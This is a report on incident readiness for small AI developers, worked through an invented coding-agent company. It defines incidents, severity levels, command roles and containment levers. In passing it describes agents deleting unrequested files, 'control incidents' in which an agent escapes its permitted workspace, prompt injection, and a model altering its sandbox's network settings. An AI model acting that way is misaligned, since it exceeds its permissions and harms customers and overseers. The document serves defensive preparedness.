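# Incident response and readiness at small AI developers

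## What an AI incident is and what a small developer has to be ready for

Incident response is the organised work of noticing that something has gone wrong with a system, limiting the harm, restoring service and learning from what happened. In computing, the practice developed to deal with break-ins, viruses and crashed servers, and much of its standard guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI developers need it for a wider range of problems. For example, an agent (a model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions) may delete files that nobody asked it to touch, or a thief may copy the model.

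The largest AI companies can give incident response to full-time staff, but a small developer has to fit it around everything else. "Small developer" here means a company that trains, fine-tunes or serves AI models with at most a few dozen staff and no full-time response team. Small companies can still cause harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what a model can do, and points to many cases involving single-purpose systems. Preparation seems to lag. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, wrote that many organisations have tested their plans against ransomware and data theft, but not many have updated them for AI. He is a lawyer reporting an impression from practice, and he cites no survey.

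The worked example is an invented company, Marram. It has eight staff: two founders (one is chief executive, the other leads engineering), four engineers, one person for sales and customer support, and one for finance, contracts and hiring. Nobody works full-time on security. Marram sells a coding agent that reads a customer's code, writes changes and runs commands to test them. The engineers built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which means they took a model whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and trained it further on their own examples. The agent runs on rented cloud servers and has 200 business customers. Marram has also published the weights of one small model, which anyone may download, run and alter.

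### Events, near misses, incidents and crises

NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents advises every organisation to start by writing its own definition of "incident", so that staff know what incident response covers. The guide defines an event as any observable occurrence in a system, such as a login, an email or a blocked connection. Nearly all events are insignificant. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence.

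The guide's replacement, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of an incident from US law. An incident is anything that jeopardises, or is about to jeopardise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", as is any violation of law or security policy. This definition fits intrusions better than malfunctions. If Marram's agent uses permissions that the customer gave it and overwrites a week of the customer's work, it is hard to say who acted without authority. A definition for AI has to start from the system's behaviour, as the one in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) does. It defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes immediate or potential harm to people or property.

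Marram needs a definition that also covers attacks. An **incident** is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or an attack on the system, causes harm or could soon do so, and which calls for a coordinated response. Language models constantly produce wrong answers, and the last condition excludes those that don't need such a response. If a customer reports a bad code suggestion and one engineer quickly corrects the problem, that is only an event. It becomes an incident when several people have to agree on what to do, or when someone has to warn customers.

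*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of AI incident to NIST's partners. In the first, AI is the object: someone steals a model, poisons its training data or plants hostile instructions in text the model will read (prompt injection). In the second, AI is the subject, and its misuse or malfunction causes harm. Marram could face both in one week if an intruder tried to steal customers' source code and a customer used the agent to write malware.

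*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a newer and narrower category called a "control incident". ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' label for the AI systems concerned.) In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent that obeys an attacker's planted instructions does not count, because the attacker instructed it. The definition does not require actual harm, so an agent that gets out of its permitted workspace and does nothing further has still caused a control incident.

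Under Marram's definition, the same escape might be only a **near miss**, an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or a late safeguard. The agencies use "near-miss" for an earlier stage, when an occurrence carried a foreseeable risk of a control incident but stopped short of one. For a company, the practical question is whether the danger has passed. If the hole the agent found is still open, harm could soon follow, and Marram has an incident even if the first escape caused no harm.

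A **crisis** is an incident that needs more than the ordinary response because it threatens the company's survival or the trust its business depends on. Microsoft, in a post on how its teams handle AI failures, describes the technical fault as the mechanism and trust as what is really under threat. A crisis can therefore start with a small fault. An embarrassing but harmless output can become a crisis if it spreads on social media, while a bad outage may not if the company tells customers about it promptly and honestly. Incident-reporting laws use other definitions, which determine legal duties but are a poor guide to which staff to alert at night.

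### Four severity levels

That decision needs a scale. A severity level is a grade, from 1 (worst) to 4 (least), that fixes who gets a call and how fast. Marram uses this one:

| Level | Meaning | Example at Marram | Who gets a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm outside the company, under way or close, and likely to spread | After an update, the agent deletes live data at several customers | Everyone, at any hour, within 15 minutes |
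| 2 | Serious harm to one customer, or good evidence of an intruder | Someone with a stolen key reads one customer's source code | The engineer on call and both founders, at any hour, within one hour |
| 3 | Little harm outside the company | The agent makes unrequested changes to a customer's test code, and the customer reverses them in minutes | The engineer on call, the same working day |
| 4 | No harm outside the company | A runaway test agent burns a few hundred dollars of Marram's own cloud budget overnight | Whoever looks after that part of the system, the next working day |

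Real incidents at levels 3 and 4 are **minor events**. Marram chose the response times itself because there is no industry norm to copy. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set up severity scoring for control incidents, but they list the scores themselves as an area for future work. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks, and no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a scale with three severity classes, but it covers only loss of control, so most of what goes wrong with a coding agent would fall outside it.

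NIST's 2012 guide ranks incidents by three factors that are still useful: how far the incident disrupts the organisation's work, how it affects the confidentiality and integrity of information, and how much time and effort recovery will take. The setting matters more with AI. Microsoft gives the example of a model whose inaccurate medical information is far more serious than its mistakes about trivia. Similarly, Marram's agent might delete a file in a student's practice project or in a payroll system. The same fault would be graded differently in each case, so whoever grades the incident has to know something about the customer. If the first person to notice an incident is unsure how severe it is, the higher level is the safer guess. Microsoft argues that a needless alarm does little harm, while a late one can do a great deal.

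### The response cycle

For more than a decade, most responders learned incident response as a cycle of four phases. *Preparation* covers everything a team does before an incident. In *detection and analysis*, the team notices a problem and works out what it is. In *containment, eradication and recovery*, it stops the problem from spreading, removes the cause and restores service. In *post-incident activity*, it draws lessons for the next round of preparation.

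NIST dropped the circular model in revision 3 of its guide, published in 2025. According to Nelson and colleagues, incidents used to be fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now they happen often and recovery can take weeks or months, so lessons held until the end come too late. Revision 3 therefore uses the six "Functions" of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Govern, Identify and Protect continue whether or not anything is wrong, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Improvement is formally part of Identify but sits between the two groups, taking in lessons from every activity at any time.

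| Older phase | Functions in revision 3 | What it means at Marram |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | List the models, datasets, keys and suppliers; agree who may switch the agent off; keep a known good version of the model |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Improvement | Watch logs and customer complaints; decide whether this is an incident and at what level |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Improvement | Stop the agent or restore an earlier model; remove the fault; test before customers return |
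| Post-incident activity | Improvement | Hold a review and give each change an owner and a date |

Nelson and colleagues leave the choice of model open. They expect larger and more technology-dependent organisations to gain most from the continuous version. Marram is tiny but depends almost entirely on technology, so it falls in between. A sensible compromise is to keep the four phases, which eight people can remember even in the middle of the night, and to adopt revision 3's practice of recording and sharing each lesson as soon as it appears. NIST, NSA and CISA have since set out advice in five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report). Making reporting a separate stage is a useful correction for a small company, where people can easily forget to tell outsiders.

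Two speakers in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of a workshop the agency held in May, argued that the planning cycle still applies when the failing system is a model. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps cloud customers with security incidents, describes AI incidents as the same cycle with new assets and new ways to fail. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity agreed, but said that agents create a weakness in every phase of it. The two differ mostly in emphasis, and neither wants a small company to start from scratch.

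### What changes when a model fails

In ordinary software, a responder reproduces a failure by rerunning the input that caused it, then finds the defect and fixes it. If the same input now gives the right result, the fix worked. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a harmful response on one run and a harmless one on the next.

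Suppose that the agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of 200. An engineer who repeats the task 200 times under the same conditions still has a 37% chance of never seeing the fault (0.995 to the power of 200), and needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same arithmetic applies after a repair, so a handful of clean tests is very weak evidence that the repair worked. Microsoft therefore keeps testing and monitoring for a watch period after each stage of a fix. Engineers can rarely recreate the same conditions unless somebody recorded them. Lambros warned that the investigation collapses if the company did not capture beforehand what it needs to reproduce the run. Marram would need to record at least the model version, the prompt, the files that the agent read and the results its tools returned.

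There may also be no single defect behind a failure, which makes the cause slow to find. Marram's agent could misbehave because of the original open-weight model, the company's own training examples, something odd in a customer's files, or an untested combination of these. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. She wants every system to have a short-term containment plan before release, covering what to do with the system in the meantime.

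Sometimes the fix is to retrain the model. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists retraining from a trusted baseline as a recovery step, with tests of robustness and performance before the model returns to full use. Marram would need days to do this and would have to pay for rented processors, so cruder measures have to come first. Microsoft blocks known bad inputs or restricts access within the first hour, widens those measures over the next 24 hours, and then repairs the model or its filters, however long that takes. A company of eight cannot match the second stage, in which Microsoft uses automated tools to work through thousands of related items, but it can follow the same order.

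Marram can do little about its published model, whatever order it works in. It can post a corrected version and a warning, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and RAND's researchers note that people can use and modify open models with little oversight.

An AI incident may also have no attacker. In 2021 Brennen's employer In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 AI incidents with the law firm BNH.AI. The incidents dated from 1988 to 2021 and had all appeared in public media. The analysts classed 95% of them as unintentional, which leaves eight or nine with an attacker. The unintentional incidents included discrimination, user error, decisions that the system had no authority to make, and data drift, where the world comes to differ from the examples a model learned from.

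The 95% figure is a share of the failures that made the news, so it doesn't measure how often such systems fail. The press probably undercounts attacks, though nobody can tell by how much. Reporters hear about a biased hiring tool because the people it rejected complain, but they seldom hear about a stolen model, since the thief keeps quiet and the victim often does too. The sample also stops in 2021, before chatbots and coding agents came into wide use and gave attackers a reason to study them. Later collections still depend on what gets reported. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, draws on popular, trade and academic press reports. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the NIST workshop that records of AI incidents rely on second-hand accounts and lack technical detail about the systems. The figure does suggest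 that a plan beginning with "find the intruder" will be the wrong plan for many AI incidents, though Marram still has to prepare for an intruder.

### What smallness changes

Nelson and colleagues describe eight kinds of role in incident response: leadership, incident handlers, technology staff, lawyers, press officers, human resources, building security, and the owners of the affected systems. At Marram, which has eight people, the head of engineering would be handler, technologist and system owner at once, and the company employs no lawyer or press officer. When one person holds several roles, some of that work stops during an incident. An engineer who is tracing a fault does not answer customers, who then draw their own conclusions from the silence.

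Suppliers run much of what Marram sells. The cloud company controls the servers, and another organisation trained the underlying model. Nelson and colleagues want the contract to set out who does what, including whether the supplier may decide alone to shut down a service. A supplier that watches many customers may spot an attack before any one of them does. But a cloud company that watches for intruders is unlikely to notice that the agent is making harmful edits, because the traffic looks normal to its monitors. Marram will have to catch that itself or hear of it from a customer.

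Marram cannot afford to keep a response team on staff, but Nelson and colleagues allow for handlers on contract or on call, and a firm may do the basic work itself and buy help for the rest. Written preparation is cheaper. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank areas of work in AI security. Developing response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but missed the top ten for importance. The respondents were judging what the whole field should build, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about how one firm should spend its budget. It does suggest that Marram might wait for others to write the templates, but few suitable ones exist yet. Nelson and colleagues mention a small-business version of their guidance only as something that "could be developed", and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident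 Management* (2026) lists readiness resources for model developers as future work.

Being small also has advantages. Saul observed that recovery depends on machine-learning engineers who know a model's history but may never have taken part in an incident response. A large company has to find those engineers and bring them in, while at Marram they already make up the response team. Both founders can join a call within minutes and decide to switch the agent off without a committee, and everyone on the call knows the product and many of the customers by name. These advantages depend on who is reachable. If the engineer who fine-tuned the current model is on a long flight, nobody else at Marram may know which training run produced it.

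## Who takes charge: incident command from fire services to an eight-person company

A serious incident at Marram may begin with one engineer and a phone. An hour later eight people could be on the call, and somebody has to decide who does what. Many software companies borrowed their method for deciding this from firefighters in California.

### The firefighters' system

In September 1970 wildfires burned across California from the Oakland Hills to the Mexican border. *The Incident Command System* (Cole, 2000) puts the toll at 885 homes, 16 deaths and about $233 million. Cole, an assistant chief in the state's forestry and fire department, writes that the response was almost as chaotic as the fires. Dozens of agencies arrived with different radio frequencies, different names for the same equipment and separate chains of command. Fire engines from the north of the state passed engines from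 the south on the same motorway, each bound for a fire hundreds of miles away. Seven fire agencies then formed a coalition, which Congress chartered in 1972, and designed the Incident Command System (ICS) as a common way of running large emergencies.

Under ICS, one person, the **incident commander**, directs the whole response. FEMA, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the commander overall authority to set strategy and tactics and to order and release resources. In the full structure, three officers handle public information, safety and liaison with other agencies, while four section chiefs run operations, planning, logistics and finance. Each person reports to only one supervisor. According to *NIMS Management*, a page from FEMA's training course, a supervisor directs three to seven people, ideally no more than five, though FEMA treats these numbers as a guideline.

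The structure grows and shrinks with the event. Commanders open a finance section only if they need one, and at a small fire one officer may do every job. In a long emergency, the staff write a new action plan for each shift. Commanders hand over command only with a briefing that covers everything essential to continuing safely, a rule that the software vendor Noggin repeats in its guide to the system. They can delegate tasks and functions but remain accountable for the incident, according to NFCC's *Organisation at an incident*, which is guidance for British fire crews.

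Cole asked current and former senior members of California's major-incident teams to rate 16 features of the Incident Command System (ICS) from 1 to 10, and 122 replied. The predefined hierarchy scored highest, at 8.8. Transfer of command came eleventh, at 7.5, and work with organisations outside government came second to last, at 6.3. Even the lowest score was above the midpoint, but the respondents had used ICS for nearly 18 years on average and had built careers in it, so the ranking is probably more informative to an outsider than the scores themselves.

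### What Google kept and what it dropped

Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from its first book on running large services, cut the structure to four roles. The commander keeps track of the whole incident and assigns work. The operations lead works on the fault, and only the operations team should change the system. The communications lead updates colleagues and customers. The planning lead takes the jobs the others have no time for, such as arranging handovers, ordering dinner and tracking temporary changes that someone will have to undo.

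Google's later chapter, *Incident Response*, keeps only the first three as its main roles. The commander holds every role they have not delegated, so one person can start a response alone and hand out roles as colleagues arrive. According to *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, Google assigns incident roles by knowledge and context, so an engineer may end up directing her own manager.

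Google advises other companies to take the parts of ICS they need, which is sensible for most of them, but leaving parts out has drawbacks. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that official revisions have simplified ICS and let critical management functions atrophy. A company without a planner or a safety officer still needs somebody to do their work, such as noticing that the engineer making changes has been awake for 20 hours.

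The most important roles to separate are commanding and debugging. Google illustrates this with an invented engineer, Mary, who is so absorbed in a failing service that she tells nobody what she is doing. A colleague changes the system without asking her and brings down what was left of it. Google then retells the story with Mary asking a colleague to take command at the start, and the response stays orderly. An early version of Google's chapter, published by the computing association USENIX, adds that a commander can keep the operations team from fixating on an unhelpful part of the problem.

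That story is a teaching device, but Google also describes a real outage in which customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters. The engineer on call declared an incident 25 minutes after the first alert and became commander by default, but she set up no formal structure, and the first people to respond investigated separately. After two and a half hours, a dozen people had joined and nobody had found the cause. She then handed command to a more experienced colleague, who made her operations lead and put someone else in charge of communications. The communications lead emailed a request for experts, and one of those who answered noticed the failing component. The team had a plausible cause within about 45 minutes of the handover. The case shows how a communications role can speed up a technical investigation, although someone might have found the fault without the new structure.

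### Roles for eight people

Marram's chief executive is probably a better first choice for incident commander than its head of engineering. The company can spare the chief executive from technical work, and the chief executive can make expensive decisions without asking anyone. The head of engineering is the obvious candidate, but that founder knows the agent best and will want to read the logs.

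| Role | Work during an incident | First choice | Alternates, in order | Can combine with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Sets the severity level, assigns work, makes or delegates decisions, approves the restart | Chief executive | One named engineer who stays off the technical work; finance manager | Communications, if the incident involves only one customer |
| Operations lead | Limits the harm and looks for the fault; controls every change to the live system | Engineer on call | Head of engineering; the next engineer on the list | Nothing, once a second person has joined |
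| Communications lead | Updates staff and customers, gathers customers' reports | Sales and support manager | Finance manager; chief executive, if not commanding | Planning and records |
| Planner and record-keeper | Keeps the shared document, lists changes to undo, arranges rest, food and outside help | Finance manager | Sales and support manager; an engineer who is off the technical work | Communications |

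At level 2, where Marram calls only the engineer on call and the two founders, the chief executive commands and also telephones the customer. The engineer on call leads operations with help from the head of engineering. At level 1, Marram calls all eight people, so each role can have its own person. In the first few minutes of any incident, the engineer who notices the problem holds every role until someone else joins, then gives that person command and goes back to the fault. It doesn't matter much if that person is the finance manager, because a commander who has to ask for plain explanations can still keep track of who is doing what.

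A level 1 call brings the opposite danger, that all eight people tire at the same rate. In a 2017 incident that lasted more than ten hours, PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, changed its commander and engineers every four hours. PagerDuty had over 400 employees at about that time, but Marram can do something similar if the first commander sends people back to bed. If the incident starts at 10 p.m., the chief executive commands until 2 a.m., the named engineer commands until 6 a.m., and then the chief executive returns. The head of engineering takes over operations at 2 a.m., so he or she should be asleep by 11 p.m. The founders should agree on this beforehand, because neither will like it during an incident.

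Handovers are a known weak point. Cole cites critics who called command transitions "blueprints for the loss of information", and describes a fire chief who gave orders as an "advisor" for an hour and a half before formally taking over. Google has the outgoing commander brief the new one by phone or video, say explicitly that command is passing, wait for a clear yes and then make sure everyone else knows. Marram should add a written half page that covers who has been harmed, what the team has changed on the live system, which explanations it has ruled out, which decisions are due and when each person last slept. The old commander stays in charge until the new one has said yes, even if a founder joins late and starts giving instructions.

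CoSAI instead offers a responsibility matrix of five activities and four roles (incident commander, AI engineer, legal and compliance, and communications). For each activity, it shows who does the work, who is accountable for it, who gives advice and who only needs to be informed.

| Activity | Commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Answers for it | Does it | Told | Told |
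| Investigate | Advises | Does it and answers for it | Told | Told |
| Take the model offline | Answers for it | Does it | Advises | Told |
| Communicate outside the company | Advises | Told | Answers for it | Does it |
| Write the review | Answers for it | Does it | Advises | Advises |

CoSAI presents this matrix as an example to adapt, and Marram would have to change a good deal of it. Marram has no legal staff to answer for public statements, so the chief executive would have to take that column, with a lawyer on call. The matrix also leaves out alternates and shifts, and arranging those is most of the problem in a company of eight. It is better than Marram's role table at showing who makes the final decision on a particular action. However, its first row makes the commander answerable for declaring an incident, and there may be no commander until the incident is declared. Google avoids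 this problem by letting whoever declares the incident take command.

### Who may stop the agent

In CoSAI's matrix, an engineer takes the model offline, the commander is accountable for the decision, and a lawyer gives advice. This arrangement suits a shutdown that the company has time to discuss. CoSAI also tells companies to clarify who has authority to disable or roll back a system, but leaves the choice to them.

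Other industries have given that authority to people low in the hierarchy. On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord. A team leader comes to help, and if the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. In a nuclear control room, a licensed operator who believes the reactor is unsafe can shut it down at once without asking the plant's managers, even though the owner loses a lot of electricity sales. Unlike the Toyota cord, this power allows no delay in which a supervisor can prevent the stop, but only a few people have it, and they have long training and many instruments to consult.

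Marram could combine the two in one rule: **anyone who thinks the agent may be causing serious harm may take it offline without asking, and must then call the engineer on call.** The rule must cover the sales and support manager too, because customers often notice a fault before engineers do. When a faulty software release disabled many Google Home speakers on a Saturday in June 2017, customers phoned, tweeted and filled the help forum that day. The support team did not give the problem the highest priority until Sunday, and nobody ever declared an incident.

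A support manager has neither an operator's training nor the instruments, and will sometimes be wrong. Whether that matters depends on the costs. Suppose that a false stop costs Marram $4,000 in refunds and staff time. Suppose also that reaching a founder for permission takes half an hour, and that in a real incident the agent would do another $36,000 of damage in that time. If the alarm is real, Marram will stop the agent sooner or later anyway, so the cost of stopping counts only when the alarm is false. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real. Stopping at once is the cheaper choice when

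*p* × $36,000 > (1 − *p*) × $4,000,

which is true whenever *p* is above 10%. If Marram has ten such alarms in a year and only two are real, stopping every time costs $32,000 in false stops, while waiting for permission costs $72,000 in extra damage.

The figures are invented, and different ones could change the answer. If half an hour's delay would do only $1,000 of damage, the employee should be at least 80% sure before stopping the product, and a phone call is the better choice. The rule therefore covers only serious harm. False stops may also do more harm as they add up, since customers lose patience with a product that keeps going down, and an abrupt stop can leave a customer's code half changed (the next section covers gentler ways to stop). But the calculation also assumes that the founder always answers within half an hour and always decides correctly, which makes waiting look better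 than it is. The company should do this arithmetic in advance, when it chooses the rule, rather than during an incident.

Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping. In the Google Home case, a developer had noticed odd traffic almost two weeks earlier and halted the release when it had reached a quarter of users. His colleagues linked the traffic to a known bug, arranged extra server capacity and resumed the release. But a different bug was responsible, and once the release reached everyone, users lost half of their requests. At Marram, only the commander should be able to approve a restart, after the operations lead has explained what has changed since the stop.

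The founders also have to support people who use the rule. If the finance manager takes the agent offline over a false alarm and spends the next morning defending herself, nobody at Marram will use it again.

### Deciding under pressure

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn whether fire commanders make decisions the way textbooks describe, by listing options and comparing their merits. At the start of the first interview, one chief said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

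*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 firefighters who averaged 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult, non-routine incident, usually from the past year, and the researchers identified 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the usual action for it. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. An expert matches the scene to a pattern, imagines how the usual action would play out, and acts if they foresee no problems.

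The interviewers looked first for signs of deliberate comparison and accepted another explanation only when they found none, which makes the low figure more believable. But the study relies on commanders' memories, and they may have forgotten options they considered briefly. The researchers also had to infer many of the alternatives, because the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between options. The study describes how experienced commanders decide but doesn't measure how often they are right.

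Marram's staff can't simply copy them. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of intuition, later concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that whether expert intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate. AI incidents meet these conditions poorly, because models behave inconsistently and causes are slow to find. Serious incidents are also rare in any one small company. The veterans in Cole's survey had worked on an average of 14.5 major incidents each. If Marram has two serious incidents a year, its chief executive will need about seven years to see as many, and the agent will be very different by then.

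A checklist can replace some of the missing experience. Airline pilots learn the first few actions for certain emergencies by heart and read the rest from a printed handbook, usually with one pilot flying while the other reads. The division of labour resembles Google's, since the person with their hands on the controls isn't also managing the list. Marram's card for the first 15 minutes could be this short:

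1. Could anyone outside the company be suffering serious harm? If yes or unsure, stop the agent.
2. Set the severity level and call the people on its list.
3. Say who commands and who may change the live system.
4. Open the shared document and write down each decision with its time.
5. Fix a time for the next update to staff and customers.

The card leaves out finding the cause, which Google puts third, after judging the impact and reducing it. Google's cluster outage shows why. Responders knew roughly where the fault was at 9:56 a.m. but spent two more hours on a precise repair. Google's review concluded that rolling back all the component images would have ended the problem by about 10 a.m.

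Checklists don't solve every incident, however. In PagerDuty's long incident, the written procedures failed, and the team spent much of the night trying other options one at a time. When lightning cut power to some of Google's disks in Belgium in 2015, staff had instructions for restoring power and for restarting most machines, but none for moving customers' work off the machines that needed a restart. The commander gave the documented jobs to the people who knew them and concentrated on the undocumented one, putting one person in charge of it and finding engineers to write new tools. Keeping routine steps from taking up the commander's attention is probably the best use of a checklist for a small team too. Commanders also need practice, and small real incidents can provide some of it, as a later section explains.

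### Teams that know each other, and people who don't

Disaster sociologists have criticised ICS for decades, mostly arguing that a hierarchy copes badly with a large disaster in which information is poor and many unconnected groups turn up to help. *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined the use of ICS in nine disasters that involved federal search-and-rescue teams. It called ICS a partial solution that works best when its users already belong to a community, the demands are routine for them, and few new groups and ways of working emerge at the scene.

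Others have found ICS more flexible. Chang (2015), in *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, cites a study of a fire department by Bigley and Roberts (2001), who concluded that its hierarchy was adjustable and therefore reliable in complex situations. Chang, a former fire officer who warns readers of his own possible bias, thinks that supporters and critics are partly describing different events, because supporters tend to have everyday operations in mind and critics tend to study catastrophes. From official documents and 28 interviews, he concluded that ICS combines fixed hierarchy with looser, cooperative working. That seems fair, and most of what could happen to Marram is closer to the everyday operations that supporters have in mind, since even an agent that deletes files at several customers, though a disaster for the company, involves far fewer organisations than a hurricane.

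Marram still only partly meets Buck and colleagues' conditions. Its eight people are a community and know how each of them reacts under stress, but the work of an incident is not routine for any of them. Their familiarity can hide this. Colleagues who normally cooperate without talking may each assume that somebody else has called the customer. At Google, two of the first responders to the cluster outage were the commander's teammates, yet the early investigation was uncoordinated.

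The community also includes only people inside the company. In a serious incident Marram may need its cloud provider, a contract investigator, a lawyer and the security staff of a large customer, and the veterans in Cole's survey gave ICS some of its lowest marks for this kind of cooperation. Customers may set up a group chat and start sharing their own fixes, a small example of the improvised organisation that the sociologists describe. Marram can't command any of these people, but it can give each outsider one named contact, normally the communications lead for customers and the planner for hired help. It can also start every call by saying who is in command and what the team needs from them, because an outsider won't know that "Sam's got it" means that Sam is the incident commander.

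## Containing the system and preserving the evidence

A decision to stop the agent is only useful if the company can carry it out. A **containment lever** is a technical action, prepared in advance, that limits harm. Marram's broadest lever is to shut down the whole product, and staff would put off using it if it were the only one.

### Eight levers

The table lists the levers roughly from least to most disruptive. The times are targets Marram set for itself, measured from the decision to use a lever until it takes effect.

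| Lever | What to build beforehand | Target | What it breaks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | A block that also ends running tasks | 2 minutes | One customer's work | The attacker opens another account |
| Limit request rates | Adjustable caps for each customer and each agent | 5 minutes | Heavy users' automated jobs | A single action does the harm |
| Tighten filters | Rules that engineers can change without a new release | 15 minutes | Some legitimate requests | The rule misses a variant of the problem |
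| Disable tools | A switch for each tool, and a read-only mode | 5 minutes | Automatic edits and testing | Another tool can do the same job |
| Revoke keys | A list of every key, what it opens and what depends on it | 15 minutes | Everything else that uses the key | Temporary passes stay valid |
| Restore an earlier model | Old weights, prompts, settings and tool code, stored together and tested | 45 minutes | Recent features | The old model has the same fault |
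| Halt training or test runs | A stop command outside the machines it stops, and regular saved copies | 5 minutes | Work since the last saved copy | The scheduler restarts the job |
| Close the service | A shutdown script, a notice and a fallback for customers | 10 minutes | Everything customers do with the agent | Background tasks carry on |

Halting runs comes late in the list because it can waste days of paid computing. But customers don't notice it, so it may be the first measure to use when an incident starts in a test.

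Unlike a chatbot, an agent can run hundreds of commands in response to one customer request, so Marram should rate-limit commands and file changes as well as requests. With a cap of ten deletions a minute, each running agent can delete at most 150 files in the 15 minutes an engineer might take to react, but the first of those deletions could be the customer's database.

Disabling tools is probably Marram's most useful containment measure, since an agent that can only read code and suggest changes is still useful to customers. The agent must not be able to change the switches that disable its tools. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, warns that a model can see and change network settings inside its sandbox (the isolated machine where it works), so the system's developers enforce the limits in the network itself. Each sandbox also tests its own isolation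 when it starts, and the run fails if the test finds a gap. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a finer control, in which each sandbox has a list of permitted destinations that operators can change during a task.

Revoking a key may not cut off access at once. Programs often exchange a key for a temporary pass, and a 12-hour pass issued just before the revocation will keep working until it expires. Marram can shorten these passes to an hour. It should also give each job its own key, because staff will hesitate to revoke one that half the company's systems share.

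Marram can mostly avoid leaving a customer's code half changed by having the agent work on a separate copy and merge only finished changes. It can then stop the agent by refusing new tasks and giving each running command two minutes to finish. If the commands are doing the damage, the engineer has to stop them immediately.

### Running for weeks without a cause

Brennen wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Most of the measures above are suited to a few hours, but the plan may have to last for weeks. Marram might go out of business if it closed its service for three weeks, so its plan has to describe a reduced service that it can keep running.

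For Marram that could be the previous model in read-only mode, with customers applying the suggested changes themselves and an engineer checking a sample of tasks each day. If the company earns $100,000 a month and loses 30% of that in read-only mode, three weeks would cost it about $21,000, compared with $70,000 if the service were closed. The plan fits on one page and names the reduced service, the person who monitors it, the message to customers and the date of the next decision.

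It also needs an exit condition that doesn't depend on finding the cause, since Microsoft warns against stalling a response while waiting for certainty. Marram could instead require a set number of clean test runs, such as 600 for the one-in-200 fault described earlier, and then return customers to full service a few at a time.

### From deployment corrections to later frameworks

Much of this approach comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *Deployment corrections* argues that tests before release will miss some dangers and that users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. Developers should therefore be able to limit who can use a released model, how often, which capabilities are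 available and for what applications, and to shut it down as a last resort. Having options milder than shutdown makes it easier to act early, on weaker evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more businesses come to rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. The framework therefore has developers do much of the work before an incident. They should agree fallbacks with customers for whom an outage would be dangerous, write the right to restrict the model into contracts, and exempt such restrictions from uptime promises, so that they don't restart too soon to avoid a penalty. A small company can do the contractual part with a few hours of a lawyer's time.

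The staffing is harder to copy. In one of the framework's invented cases, a model starts giving irrelevant answers at 1 a.m. An automatic limit closes it to all but a short list of essential users, and a security team on night duty works out what is happening by 5 a.m. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down on the authority of a written playbook. Until then, the essential users get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests because they are exempt from the limit. Marram has no night team, so its automatic limits would have to contain the problem until somebody woke up.

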